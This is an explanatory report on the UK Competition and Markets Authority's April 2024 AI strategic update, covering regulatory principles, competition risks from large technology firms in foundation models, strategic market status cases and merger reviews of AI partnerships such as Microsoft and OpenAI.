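# The UK Competition and Markets Authority's AI strategic update of April 2024

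## What the government asked and what the CMA answered

On 29 April 2024 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the United Kingdom's main competition and consumer protection regulator, published a short document titled "CMA AI strategic update". The CMA (2024) used it to tell the government what risks it saw in artificial intelligence (AI), which legal powers it could use against them, what staff it had for the work and what it planned to do next. Ministers had asked for the update that February and had sent similar requests to other regulators. The requests were part of a policy under which Britain would pass no general AI law and each existing regulator would deal with AI in its own field.

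The CMA is a government department without a minister at its head. It enforces the bans on anti-competitive behaviour, reviews mergers, investigates whole markets where competition may be working badly, and enforces consumer law against unfair commercial practices and contract terms. These functions cover every industry, so the CMA did not need a new mandate to look at AI.

Much of the update concerns foundation models, which are large machine-learning models that developers train on vast amounts of data and that firms can use to build many different products. Most of the update's competition analysis comes from *AI Foundation Models* (2024), a separate paper that the CMA had published on 11 April (the "update paper").

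### The white paper and the ministers' letter

The policy dates from March 2023, when the UK government published a white paper, a formal statement of policy, on AI regulation. It decided against a new AI regulator, which it expected to cause confusion and to cut across the work of the existing ones. It also chose to regulate the uses of AI and leave the technology itself alone. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop, in the government's example, should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot in medical diagnosis. To keep the regulators roughly in line with one another, the government gave them five principles:

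- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and securely, and those responsible should keep identifying and managing the risks.
- Transparency and explainability: people should know when and why an AI system is in use, and should be able to understand, to an appropriate degree, how it reaches its decisions.
- Fairness: AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
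- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for an AI system at each stage of its life.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge an AI decision that harms them.

The principles had no legal force. Regulators were to apply them at their own discretion, using their existing powers. The government expected to legislate later to require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, but said it would not do so if the voluntary phase showed no need for it. Even under such a duty, a regulator could conclude that its sector required no action on a given principle.

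The CMA backed this plan in 2023. In *The Competition and Markets Authority's response to government's White Paper*, it supported the voluntary start and agreed that a "due regard" duty could make the principles more effective. It also pointed out that, because the government had put no new obligations on companies, regulators could not enforce the principles directly and could act only where a principle coincided with their existing powers.

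On 14 February 2024 two cabinet ministers, Michelle Donelan (science, innovation and technology) and Kemi Badenoch (business and trade), wrote to the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell. Donelan and Badenoch (2024), in *Letter from DSIT and DBT Secretaries of State*, asked the CMA to publish its strategic approach to AI by 30 April. Respondents to the white paper had wanted more detail on how regulators would interpret the principles, so that industry could prepare and civil society could scrutinise. The ministers left form and substance to the CMA as an independent regulator, and suggested eight topics in an annex:

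1. how AI falls within the regulator's responsibilities and legislation;
2. steps towards adopting the white paper's principles, if possible with concrete examples;
3. guidance, published or planned, on how the principles interact with existing law;
4. work to understand and manage AI risks in its field;
5. overlaps with the responsibilities of other regulators;
6. joint work with other regulators;
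7. its present capability compared with what it needs, if possible with the number of staff working partly or fully on AI, the budget for AI and the specialist skills required;
8. plans for the next 12 months.

### The CMA's own six principles

The CMA met the deadline with a day to spare. On the matter of principles, though, it answered with a list of its own.

That list came out of a review of foundation models which the CMA had opened in May 2023. In September 2023, after it had engaged with more than 70 developers, businesses, consumer groups and academics, it put forward seven principles in a press release, *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*. One of the seven, "flexibility", meant the freedom to switch between models or to use several at once. By April 2024 the CMA had moved that idea into "choice", which left six:

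- Access: developers can obtain data, computing power, expertise and funding without undue restrictions, and the first to succeed do not gain an entrenched advantage.
- Diversity: the market keeps up a variety of models and of business models, with open-source models alongside closed ones.
- Choice: businesses and consumers can decide how to use foundation models, switch between providers and take their data with them.
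- Fair dealing: firms do not engage in anti-competitive conduct such as self-preferencing (a platform favouring its own products) or tying and bundling (selling one product only, or on better terms, together with another).
- Transparency: businesses and consumers have the right information about the risks and limitations of the models, and know when a service uses one.
- Accountability: developers and deployers answer for what the models produce, each for the part it controls.

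The April revision changed the emphasis of the principles as well as their number. The law firm Slaughter and May noted in *CMA publishes AI Foundation Models update paper* that the CMA now put more weight on partnerships and on firms active at several levels of the industry. Under access, diversity and choice, the CMA used the same words to warn that such firms and partnerships must not reduce their rivals' ability to compete.

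In the update paper, the CMA "urged" firms to align their practices with the six principles. The principles themselves are not binding. Firms must obey competition and consumer law, which some of the principles follow much more closely than others. Fair dealing mostly restates that law. Diversity describes how a healthy market should look, so it is hard to see how a single firm could breach it.

Side by side, the government's list and the CMA's list overlap less than the shared vocabulary suggests.

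| Government principle | Nearest CMA principle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | None | No counterpart |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency | Match on information for users; the CMA leaves out explainability |
| Fairness | Fair dealing | A shared word with different meanings: legal rights, discrimination and market outcomes for the government, anti-competitive conduct for the CMA |
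| Accountability and governance | Accountability | Close match; the CMA adds a responsibility to foster a competitive market |
| Contestability and redress | None | No counterpart |
| None, except "unfair market outcomes" under fairness | Access, diversity, choice | Conditions for competition, which the government did not spell out |

The fairness row is the most likely to mislead, because the CMA's "fair dealing" corresponds roughly to one small part of the government's fairness principle. In an example from the white paper, a lender's AI tool offers worse terms to applicants of a certain race, which breaches the government's principle but doesn't involve fair dealing. Self-preferencing by a dominant platform breaches fair dealing, and would probably also breach the government's principle as an unfair market outcome.

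### Did the CMA apply the white paper's principles?

The CMA's six principles could be read as the government's five restated in terms of competition and consumer law, and there is some evidence that the CMA intended this. On the web page for its foundation model review, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), it introduced the project by referring to the white paper and its five principles. In its 2023 response to the white paper, the CMA said that any principles from the review would inform how it applied the government's framework.

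The text of the update does not support this reading. The CMA says its principles are intended to "complement" the government's approach, and it names the white paper's five principles only in a footnote. It does not discuss them individually, and two have no equivalent in the CMA's own list.

This is odd because the CMA had already gone through all five principles in its 2023 response. On safety, it said that it looked at the subject only through "narrow lenses", and gave as an example its consumer cases against Amazon and Google, which depended partly on whether their AI systems for detecting fake reviews were robust enough. On transparency, it warned of recommendations that look objective to customers but are driven by payments to the firm. It found considerable overlap between fairness and its own work but left most questions of discrimination to equality law. It said companies were responsible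 for the effects of the AI systems they deploy, but conceded that pricing algorithms that learn to collude without any human intention would pose a novel problem. It described a complaint to a regulator as one way for injured parties to contest a decision and eventually obtain redress.

Donelan and Badenoch had expressly allowed regulators to point to existing material, so a single cross-reference to the 2023 response would have met much of their request. The update does not include one. A company that read only the update would learn what kind of AI market the CMA hoped to see, but nothing about how the CMA understood contestability.

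### Staff, budget and the other items in the annex

The CMA answered fully on most of the other topics. It explained its legal powers, set out three risks to competition and several to consumers, described its work with other regulators and listed its plans. It said less about guidance. It was considering whether to advise firms on consumer law in AI markets, but it mentioned no guidance on the government's five principles.

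The CMA's answer is weakest on capability. Ministers had asked how many people worked on AI, but the CMA gave the size of whole units. Its data, technology and analytics unit had over 80 people, including data scientists, engineers, behavioural scientists and digital forensics specialists, and "a number" of them had expertise relevant to AI. Its Digital Markets Unit had around 70 people and was preparing for new powers over the largest technology firms under a bill then before Parliament. The CMA planned to have about 200 people across the organisation working on those powers, and it had appointed nine outside experts to advise on digital matters. It gave no budget for AI and did not compare the skills it had with the skills it needed, though that comparison was arguably the more useful half of the question.

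The missing headcount is excusable. An economist on a cloud computing inquiry may spend a third of the week on AI, so any single figure would depend on arbitrary choices about whom to include. That does not explain why the CMA gave no budget, or why it did not offer even a rough estimate.

The figures are also a poor baseline for later years because the CMA has since reorganised. A 2025 CMA blog post, *Driving business and investor insight across our work*, described a new directorate for data, technology and insight, which now houses the CMA's technical specialists. Menon (2026), in *Digital markets unit at UK's CMA has shrunk*, reported that the Digital Markets Unit's staff had fallen by 16 percent since it gained its powers, citing figures released under freedom of information law. The target of 200 counted people across the whole CMA, so a smaller unit does not prove that the CMA missed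 it, but the CMA was clearly planning for growth in 2024.

Ministers had also shown interest in regulators' own use of AI. The CMA was piloting AI tools to help staff review the evidence in its cases, under an internal framework based on safety, ethics, transparency and accountability. By 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA offers guidance on mitigating algorithm risks*, the CMA was screening markets for collusion between algorithms and developing machine learning and AI agents for its screening work.

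### The CMA's advice to the government

In the update, the CMA also advised ministers that AI rules so burdensome that only large companies can comply would raise barriers for smaller firms and for newcomers with disruptive business models, and so harm competition. The government's white paper had reported a similar concern from industry, that small firms often cannot afford both to work through complex rules and to build new technology. The CMA named no actual or proposed rule that would have this effect, and it did not discuss how to weigh the danger against whatever harm a rule might prevent. Its point is sound as a general caution but gives little help in judging any particular rule.

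The CMA concluded that the government should make market competition an explicit objective of its work on AI. It fully endorsed the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's recommendation to do this, made in a report on large language models, the foundation models that work with text. The committee was concerned about a somewhat different danger, regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own interests. It saw developers of open and closed models each lobbying for rules that would suit them, and wanted a competition objective to guard against capture.

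Donelan (2024) had already sent the committee the government's reply on 17 April, twelve days before the update, although the UK government's *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024) became public only on 2 May. She wrote that a thriving and competitive market made innovation possible, and that the bill then before Parliament would give the CMA the tools to deal with competition problems in AI. She did not adopt the objective. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, wrote back to repeat the demand, as Computer Weekly reported in *Lords say government must 'go beyond' current approach to LLMs*.

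In a second letter, on 16 May, Donelan (2024) replied that competition in digital markets was already a core objective of the government's Plan for Digital Regulation. This came close to the request but did not meet it, because the committee and the CMA wanted the government to take competition into account whenever it made policy on AI, including policy with some other purpose such as safety. Donelan came closest to this when she gave an assurance that, before legislating, the government would consider whether new measures would unduly dampen innovation and competition.

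### The white paper's approach since 2024

On 1 May 2024 the government gathered the updates of 13 regulators, including the Bank of England and the schools inspectorate, on a single page. In *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024) it promised to review them as part of assessing whether the framework was effective. It does not appear to have published such a review. A general election in July brought in a Labour government.

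On 28 January 2026 the new ministers, Kendall and Kyle (2026), asked regulators for another round of plans in *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*. The plans were due by May 2026, with a report every year after that. The letter went to 19 regulators, including the CMA, according to UKTN's *Ministers call on regulators to enable safe AI adoption* (2026). Donelan and Badenoch had asked mainly about risks and principles. Kendall and Kyle instead asked how each regulator would help firms adopt AI through guidance on existing rules, approval processes that can handle products that change after approval, wider access to data, and "sandboxes" where firms can try out products under supervision. They did not mention the five principles. The data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), published its response on 29 May.

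Progress had been slow until then. In February, Hersey (2026) wrote in *In UK's plan for AI-fueled growth* that the government had made less progress on regulation than on any other part of its AI action plan.

By autumn the government had begun to doubt that existing regulators would be enough for the most advanced systems. In September, Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that nobody should assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient". In October the government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the addition would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. That would be a real departure from the white paper, because the government would act on developers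 itself instead of relying on regulators' existing powers.

The government has not yet introduced a general AI law. On 30 November 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Two days later, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that the government would seek common international standards through its G20 presidency in 2027 before introducing dedicated legislation at home. The "due regard" duty, which the government expected in its white paper to introduce after the voluntary phase, remains an intention.

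## How large technology firms could restrict competition in AI

The CMA's main worry about foundation models concerned firms that were already powerful before the AI boom. In the update, the CMA argued that a few of them could shape AI markets to suit themselves and leave businesses and consumers with less choice, lower quality and higher prices. The argument has three premises:

1. Some of these firms hold strong positions in what developers need to build a model: computing power, data and expertise.
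2. They also control routes by which AI products reach users, such as search engines, phones and office software.
3. They have market power in other digital markets, and AI may threaten it.

The first two premises imply that the firms can hold back rivals, and the third implies that they have an incentive to. A firm with both the ability and the incentive could protect its existing business and extend its power into new ones. The CMA warned that this could happen but did not say that any firm had already done it.

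In July 2024 the CMA, the European Commission and two US agencies issued a joint statement on competition in AI, according to JD Supra's *The UK's CMA and AI Foundation Models* (2024).

### Where the five largest firms stood in 2024

The CMA mapped the positions of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft along the AI value chain, which runs from chips and data, through model development, to the products people use.

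| Step | Amazon | Apple | Google | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Yes | | Yes | | Yes |
| Data | | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model development | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Partnerships with model developers | Yes | | Yes | | Yes |
| Platforms for releasing models | Yes | | Yes | | Yes |
| Search | | | Yes | | Yes |
| Social media | | | | Yes | |
| Phones and their app stores | | Yes | Yes | | |
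| PC operating systems and office software | | Yes | Yes | | Yes |

The map records presence and leaves out strength. Microsoft gets the same mark for search as Google, whose search engine is many times larger.

The argument applies in full only to Google and Microsoft, the only firms that appear at nearly every step of the map. Amazon sells computing power but has none of the listed routes to ordinary users, while Apple has phones and computers but neither of the listed inputs. The scarcest input in 2024, the accelerator chips used to train and run large models, came mainly from Nvidia, which is not one of the five firms.

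### Restricting inputs

The first of the three risks the CMA identifies is that a firm controlling an input will withhold it from competitors. One such input is computing power, which most developers rent from cloud providers that run large data centres.

A company that sells both cloud computing and an AI assistant could hold back a start-up that trains its models on that cloud. It could do this without refusing service, by giving the start-up new chips last or charging it more. If the start-up's next model came out six months late, the company could by then have signed up many of the customers who might have bought it. The CMA's update paper gives two possible motives for such conduct: to protect the company's own models or a partner's, or to protect a related business, such as search, from rivals that would need a capable model to challenge it.

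The tactic works only if the start-up's alternatives are poor, whether because chips are scarce, moving is expensive or the other providers have the same motive. Otherwise the start-up can go elsewhere, and the cloud provider loses a paying customer. Chips were scarce in April 2024, though the CMA saw signs of change, as Intel, AMD and the big cloud providers were all bringing out their own chips.

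The best evidence on the alternatives comes from the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*, which an independent group of panel members completed on 31 July 2025. The group estimated that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each had 30–40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in 2024, and Google had 5–10%. Fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. Microsoft and AWS had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, and the group expected their lead to last. It calculated that if prices were 5% too high, UK customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year.

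So the first premise holds for cloud computing in general, but the findings on AI were more mixed. The group judged Microsoft, AWS and Google strong in the specialised computing that AI developers use, and other cloud providers much weaker. But it concluded that AI had not yet materially changed competition in cloud services, and it did not identify a provider that had withheld computing power from an AI developer.

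The group did find that Microsoft's software pricing weakened its two main cloud rivals, AWS and Google. Both buy Microsoft software, such as Windows Server, that they need to serve some of their own cloud customers. For certain products, Microsoft charged them more than it charged some customers of its own cloud. This is an example of the CMA's first risk, with software as the input. Microsoft and AWS both rejected the report, according to IT Pro's *‘Misses the mark’*.

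### Distorting choice

The second risk, at the other end of the value chain, is that a firm could use a product people already have to steer them towards its own AI. The CMA gave the example of Copilot, the assistant that Microsoft was building into Office, Windows and Bing using OpenAI's models.

A company whose 500 employees work in Microsoft Office all day may well choose Copilot even if it would have chosen a rival assistant on equal terms. Copilot appears in the toolbar, can read the company's files and goes on the existing bill. The rival might be better at the company's work, but someone has to buy it separately and put it through a security check, and it may not get the same access to the files. Copilot's advantage can then grow, because a product with more users can generate more data for improving the model behind it.

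The CMA acknowledged that such integration brings innovation and efficiency. An assistant that can read a user's documents is more useful than one that can't, so banning the combination would make the product worse. A regulator would do better to ask whether rivals can get the same access on fair terms.

The third risk, that partnerships between AI firms extend existing market power, belongs to merger law.

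### Would restricting rivals pay?

A firm's ability to restrict competition is easier to show than its incentive to do so. Robert Bork and other Chicago school scholars popularised the economic argument that a monopolist usually has little to gain from taking over the market for a complementary product, because it can already collect its profit through the price of its own product.

Suppose, for illustration, that a customer values office software with an assistant at £40 a month, and that the assistant costs £4 to supply and is useless without the software. If rivals sell assistants at cost, the software's owner can charge £36 for the software. If it shuts them out and sells both products for £40, it still earns £36 after paying for the assistant. If a rival's assistant raises the value of the package to £45, the owner does better by letting that rival in, because it can then charge £41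 for the software.

The result depends on the assistant being useless without the software. The economists Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman showed in 2002 that tying can be profitable when the maker of a complement might later enter the monopolist's market. An AI agent that drafts documents and does calculations itself could eventually reduce people's need for Word or Excel, and Microsoft would then have a reason to keep rival agents weak.

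This makes the third premise the crucial one, but the CMA offered the least evidence for it in 2024. The premise has since become more plausible. In *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), the CMA's Board described AI as reshaping office software and listed Copilot and business products from OpenAI and Anthropic as already becoming commonplace.

However, the same observation counts against the CMA's fears, since those two companies reached business customers without owning an office suite. The CMA had acknowledged in April 2024 that innovation was rapid and that several developers were competing intensely. Developers had released more than 120 foundation models in about six months. The CMA was concerned that these conditions might not last, because markets with network effects or large returns to data can tip towards one or two providers.

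Whether AI markets have become more concentrated since then depends on the step in the value chain. Cloud infrastructure remains highly concentrated. Microsoft's share has risen since 2020 while AWS's has fallen, which has shifted the lead between them but not opened the market much to other firms. The market for workplace assistants looks more competitive, but the evidence is a list of popular products, which is much weaker than data on market shares.

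### Three older concerns about algorithms

The CMA also repeated three concerns from its 2021 paper on algorithms. They do not depend on foundation models, and two of them could arise in almost any industry.

The risk most relevant to large technology firms is self-preferencing, where a firm uses its recommendation systems to favour its own products over those of other sellers. The harm is greatest where those sellers have no other way to reach customers.

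Pricing software can help firms collude. If competing sellers let algorithms set their prices, and each algorithm reacts immediately to a rival's discount, no seller gains much by cutting its price and all prices can stay high.

The third concern is that an established firm could use AI to target offers at customers who are likely to leave. Suppose the firm has a million customers who pay £20 a month, and a newcomer charges £15. Matching that price for everyone would cost the firm £5 million a month. If an AI system can pick out the 50,000 customers most likely to switch, matching it for them alone costs £250,000. The newcomer then struggles to win its first customers. Those 50,000 pay less, so the practice harms consumers overall only if it drives the newcomer out or discourages others from entering the market.

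### Strategic market status

The bill the CMA was counting on in April 2024 became the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (DMCC Act). The Act's digital markets part, in force since January 2025, lets the CMA designate a firm as having strategic market status (SMS) in a particular digital activity, such as running a search engine.

The Act sets two main conditions. The firm must have substantial and entrenched market power in the activity, which the CMA has to judge by looking at least five years ahead. It must also have a position of strategic significance, which requires at least one of four things: great size, many other businesses that rely on the activity, the ability to extend its power into other activities, or strong influence over how other firms behave. The third is close to the CMA's argument about AI. Only firms with turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion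 in the UK can qualify.

The CMA has nine months to decide whether to designate a firm as having strategic market status (SMS). If it does, it can impose conduct requirements, which Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business* describes as "bespoke legal obligations" on the firm's future conduct. The CMA can set these rules in advance, whereas under ordinary competition law it must first prove that a firm has broken a general prohibition. A designation does not mean that the firm has done anything wrong.

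The Act also lets the CMA observe a designated firm's algorithms and have them tested, which is particularly useful for investigating self-preferencing. An outsider can see that a platform ranks its own product first but not why. The CMA could have the firm rerun the ranking without brand names and compare the results.

In April 2024 the CMA named computing power, search, mobile ecosystems and productivity software as areas it might investigate. By December 2026 it had acted in all four, but had opened formal strategic market status (SMS) cases in only three.

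#### Computing power

The cloud inquiry group recommended that the CMA prioritise SMS investigations of Microsoft and AWS. The group considered this the only effective way to deal fully with the problems it had found.

The Board decided otherwise in March 2026. The CMA's chair, Doug Gurr, took no part in the decision. Microsoft and AWS had offered voluntary changes, which the CMA set out alongside the decision. They would waive egress fees (charges for moving data out of a cloud) for at least 180 days for customers who switch, and would charge customers who use several clouds at once no more than cost. They would also connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. The Board argued that these changes would bring results sooner, and it kept the option of a formal investigation.

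Reactions were mixed. In IT Pro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*, Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud provider Civo, said that voluntary arrangements outside the SMS framework would have no real impact. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, argued that abolishing egress fees does little for competition and that lawmakers should target the large providers' product bundles.

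The CMA's first progress check, in October 2026, partly supports the critics. According to *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026), AWS and Microsoft had dropped the switching fees and begun to connect their data centres to rivals', but customers still faced barriers. The CMA now wants the two companies to make it easier to manage logins and access across clouds. It plans another update in spring 2027.

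The voluntary changes should help businesses that want to leave their cloud provider, but none of them addresses AI developers' access to chips, the problem the CMA started with in 2024. In the update, the CMA promised a paper on accelerator chips, and a further update on foundation models in autumn 2024. The Board cited neither in its March 2026 decision.

#### Search and phones

In October 2025, the CMA designated Google as having strategic market status in search, and Apple and Google as having it in mobile platforms, according to The Next Web's *The CMA opens its fourth Strategic Market Status case into Microsoft*.

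The search designation covers the AI features inside Google's search engine, including AI Overviews, the written summaries that appear above the links. It excludes Gemini, Google's separate assistant, though the CMA said it would keep this under review. The distinction is awkward because people increasingly ask assistants the questions they used to type into a search engine. If Google moves users from search to Gemini, the search rules will no longer cover the service they use.

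In January 2026 the CMA proposed its first conduct requirements for search. Google would have to let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews. It would also have to show choice screens on Android phones and in its Chrome browser so that users can pick their search engine.

The CMA has relied more on persuasion for phones. It accepted voluntary commitments from Apple and Google on their app stores instead of imposing formal requirements, according to Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*. In October 2026 it consulted on access to Apple's contactless technology, according to Telecompaper's *UK Weekly* (2026). Neither measure is mainly about AI.

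#### Office software

The Microsoft case most closely matches the 2024 update's argument. The CMA opened it on 14 May 2026, partly because Microsoft had made no material progress on the licensing terms that the cloud group had criticised, and partly because AI was spreading quickly through office software.

On 16 October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft. The proposal covers PC operating systems, office software, security software, server operating systems and databases (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). The CMA attributes Microsoft's strength partly to the barriers customers face when switching. It has so far reached no findings on AI, but it plans to investigate whether customers can freely choose the AI tools that suit them best and whether other providers can compete with Copilot on equal terms.

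Microsoft disagrees with the proposal. According to Stanciuc, it replied that all its products, including Copilot, are open and work with those of other companies. The CMA can check this claim, for instance by comparing Copilot's access to a customer's files with the access available to a rival assistant.

The CMA published the responses to its consultation on 2 December and must decide by 13 February 2027 whether to designate Microsoft, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). That deadline falls nearly three years after the CMA first used Copilot as its example. If the CMA designates Microsoft, any conduct requirement will still need a separate legal process.

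## When an AI partnership counts as a merger

The third risk the CMA identified in April 2024 was that partnerships between AI firms could reinforce existing market power or extend it along the value chain. A large technology firm can gain influence over a potential rival without buying it, by investing in the start-up, supplying its computing power and distributing its models.

In the update paper, the CMA counted more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia. The number alone is weak evidence of harm, because the deals could range from distribution agreements to investments of several billion dollars. The CMA accepted that these deals can help competition and that independent developers may need them to succeed. But it was wary of large firms using them to "quash competitive threats", and said firms may have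 structured some deals to stay outside merger control.

Four factors would make the CMA more concerned about a partnership:

- one partner already has power over an input that model development depends on;
- the models are highly capable, with significant future potential;
- one partner already has power in markets where firms use the models or could use them;
- one partner gains influence over how the other develops or deploys its models, particularly if the two exchange information and their incentives can align.

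The CMA promised to monitor partnerships closely and to step up its merger reviews to clarify which kinds of partnership fall within the merger rules. This clarification was necessary because the four factors mostly describe the harm a partnership might do, while the merger rules apply only if one firm has gained enough control over another, so a partnership that looks harmful can fall outside them.

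### The legal tests

The CMA can review a deal as a merger only if it amounts to a "relevant merger situation". This requires two businesses ("enterprises" in the law) to cease to be distinct by coming under common ownership or control. The deal must also pass one of three size tests. If the deal has already been completed, the CMA has four months to refer it for an in-depth investigation, counted from completion or from the day the material facts became public, whichever is later.

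UK merger law has three levels of control:

- Material influence: the ability to influence another firm's commercial policy materially, for instance by vetoing proposals.
- De facto control: the ability to determine that policy without owning a controlling interest.
- Legal control: a controlling interest, typically more than half of the votes.

Moving up a level counts as a new merger. Gaining more influence within the same level does not.

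A company can have material influence over another while owning well under half of its shares. The broadcaster BSkyB gained such influence over its rival ITV in 2006 with a 17.9% stake. Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships* cited that case as a precedent for taking the larger firm's experience and scale into account, which matters when a company the size of Microsoft or Google deals with a start-up.

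The DMCC Act changed the size tests in January 2025. The UK government's 2026 consultation on competition law, *Refining Our Competition Regime*, describes the current share-of-supply and hybrid tests.

| Test | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Turnover | The target has UK turnover above £100 million (£70 million before 2025) |
| Share of supply | The firms together supply or buy at least 25% of some category of goods or services in the UK, the deal increases that share, and at least one of them has UK turnover above £10 million |
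| Hybrid (new in 2025) | One firm alone has a share of at least 33% and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a link to the UK |

The hybrid test can cover AI deals that the turnover and share-of-supply tests do not. Suppose a cloud provider with 35% of the UK market gains influence over a model developer that has UK sales of £20 million and sells no cloud services. The developer is too small for the turnover test. The deal also leaves the provider's share of cloud services at 35%, so it fails the share-of-supply test unless the CMA can find another category in which the two firms overlap. It would pass the hybrid test if the provider's UK turnover is high enough.

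### Dependence on a supplier

Control usually comes from shares, voting rights and board seats. A company with none of these can still influence an AI developer by supplying the computing power the developer needs, because few other companies can supply it.

Suppose a developer has agreed to buy all its computing power from one cloud provider, and wants to launch an office assistant that would compete with the provider's own. The provider has no vote on the plan, but it decides how soon the developer gets the next batch of chips and can hold the developer to the exclusive contract when capacity runs short. The developer knows this and may drop the assistant without being asked.

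The CMA's decision in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) sets out its approach to such contracts. The CMA asks whether the arrangement makes the developer so dependent on the supplier that the supplier can influence or control the developer's commercial policy. It applies similar reasoning to investors, and to licences that give a partner a veto over how the developer sells its technology.

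A developer that can easily buy elsewhere is not dependent on its supplier, however large its contract. A long contract also protects the developer by obliging the supplier to deliver.

### Five cases

Between December 2023 and March 2025 the CMA examined five AI deals, three of which involved Microsoft.

Microsoft invested only about $16 million in the French developer Mistral AI, according to The Verge Today's *UK regulators won’t investigate Microsoft’s Mistral AI partnership*. The two companies also had agreements on computing power and distribution. The CMA considered whether these gave Microsoft material influence over Mistral and concluded that they did not.

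In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the team at Inflection AI, an American start-up, and licensed its technology, but did not buy the company. The law defines an enterprise as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business. The CMA decided that the team, its know-how and the licence together met that definition, so the deal was a merger. It cleared the deal, mainly because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was a weak competitor to ChatGPT, as Tech Monitor reported.

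This is the most useful precedent of the five. It shows that a firm cannot avoid merger control by hiring a start-up's people instead of buying the company. Microsoft hired nearly everyone, so it remains unclear how small a team would still count.

Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, according to ITPro's *Industry body hits out at CMA*, and Google committed $2 billion in 2023, according to Verdict. Anthropic's UK turnover was below the then £70 million threshold, which Tech Monitor described as decisive in the Amazon case. In the Google case, the CMA also found that Google had not gained material influence, the East Anglian Daily Times reported.

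| Deal and date of decision | Legal question | Finding | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft/Mistral, 17 May 2024: small investment, computing power, distribution | Did Microsoft gain material influence? | No merger | Too little influence |
| Microsoft/Inflection, 4 September 2024: $650 million deal for a team and a licence | Do a team and a licence make an enterprise? | Merger; the CMA cleared it | Inflection was a weak competitor |
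| Amazon/Anthropic, 27 September 2024: $4 billion investment | Was the deal large enough in UK terms? | No merger | The deal failed the size tests |
| Alphabet/Anthropic, 19 November 2024: $2 billion commitment | Did Google gain material influence? | No merger | No material influence; turnover too low |
| Microsoft/OpenAI, 5 March 2025: over $13 billion invested, computing power, licence | Had material influence become de facto control? | No merger | Strong influence, but short of control |

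The Amazon case might go further today, because Amazon's 30–40% share of basic cloud infrastructure could be enough to meet the hybrid test. The CMA would then have to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. The new test would not change the outcome for Google, because the CMA found no material influence in that case.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and had put in more than $13 billion by the end of 2024, which made it the largest investor. It was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power and held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property. It had no right to appoint a director.

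Microsoft told the CMA that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. This admission probably helped Microsoft's case, because the four-month period for reviewing its acquisition of material influence had long passed, and the CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence, but later gave the CMA examples of how Microsoft could put pressure on it.

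In 2019 the CMA saw no reason to investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, because AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about a further $10 billion investment. The CMA again decided not to investigate, because it thought Microsoft already had material influence over OpenAI and the new agreements did not increase that influence.

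#### The events of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him. A large majority of OpenAI's staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and Microsoft confirmed that it would hire anyone who came. By the evening of 21 November Altman had his job back, and most of the board was leaving.

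A supplier and investor that could bring back a chief executive against the board's wishes might well control the company, so the CMA opened an investigation on 8 December to determine whether it did.

After reading internal documents from both companies, the CMA described Microsoft as "an influential actor, rather than a driver". Microsoft had received less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal and had little direct contact with the board afterwards. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but it gave weight to the part he, his executives and the staff played. When the companies discussed the new board, Microsoft gave its views through Altman and did not have the decisive say.

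#### The other evidence

Microsoft's financial influence over OpenAI weakened during the investigation. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Nvidia and Microsoft. Microsoft had gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the board of OpenAI's non-profit in December 2023, but gave up that right in July 2024.

The evidence on intellectual property was mixed. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI also discussed a deal with Apple to build ChatGPT into Apple's devices, which did go ahead. But Microsoft seems to have been content with that deal, so it is weaker evidence of OpenAI's independence than it looks.

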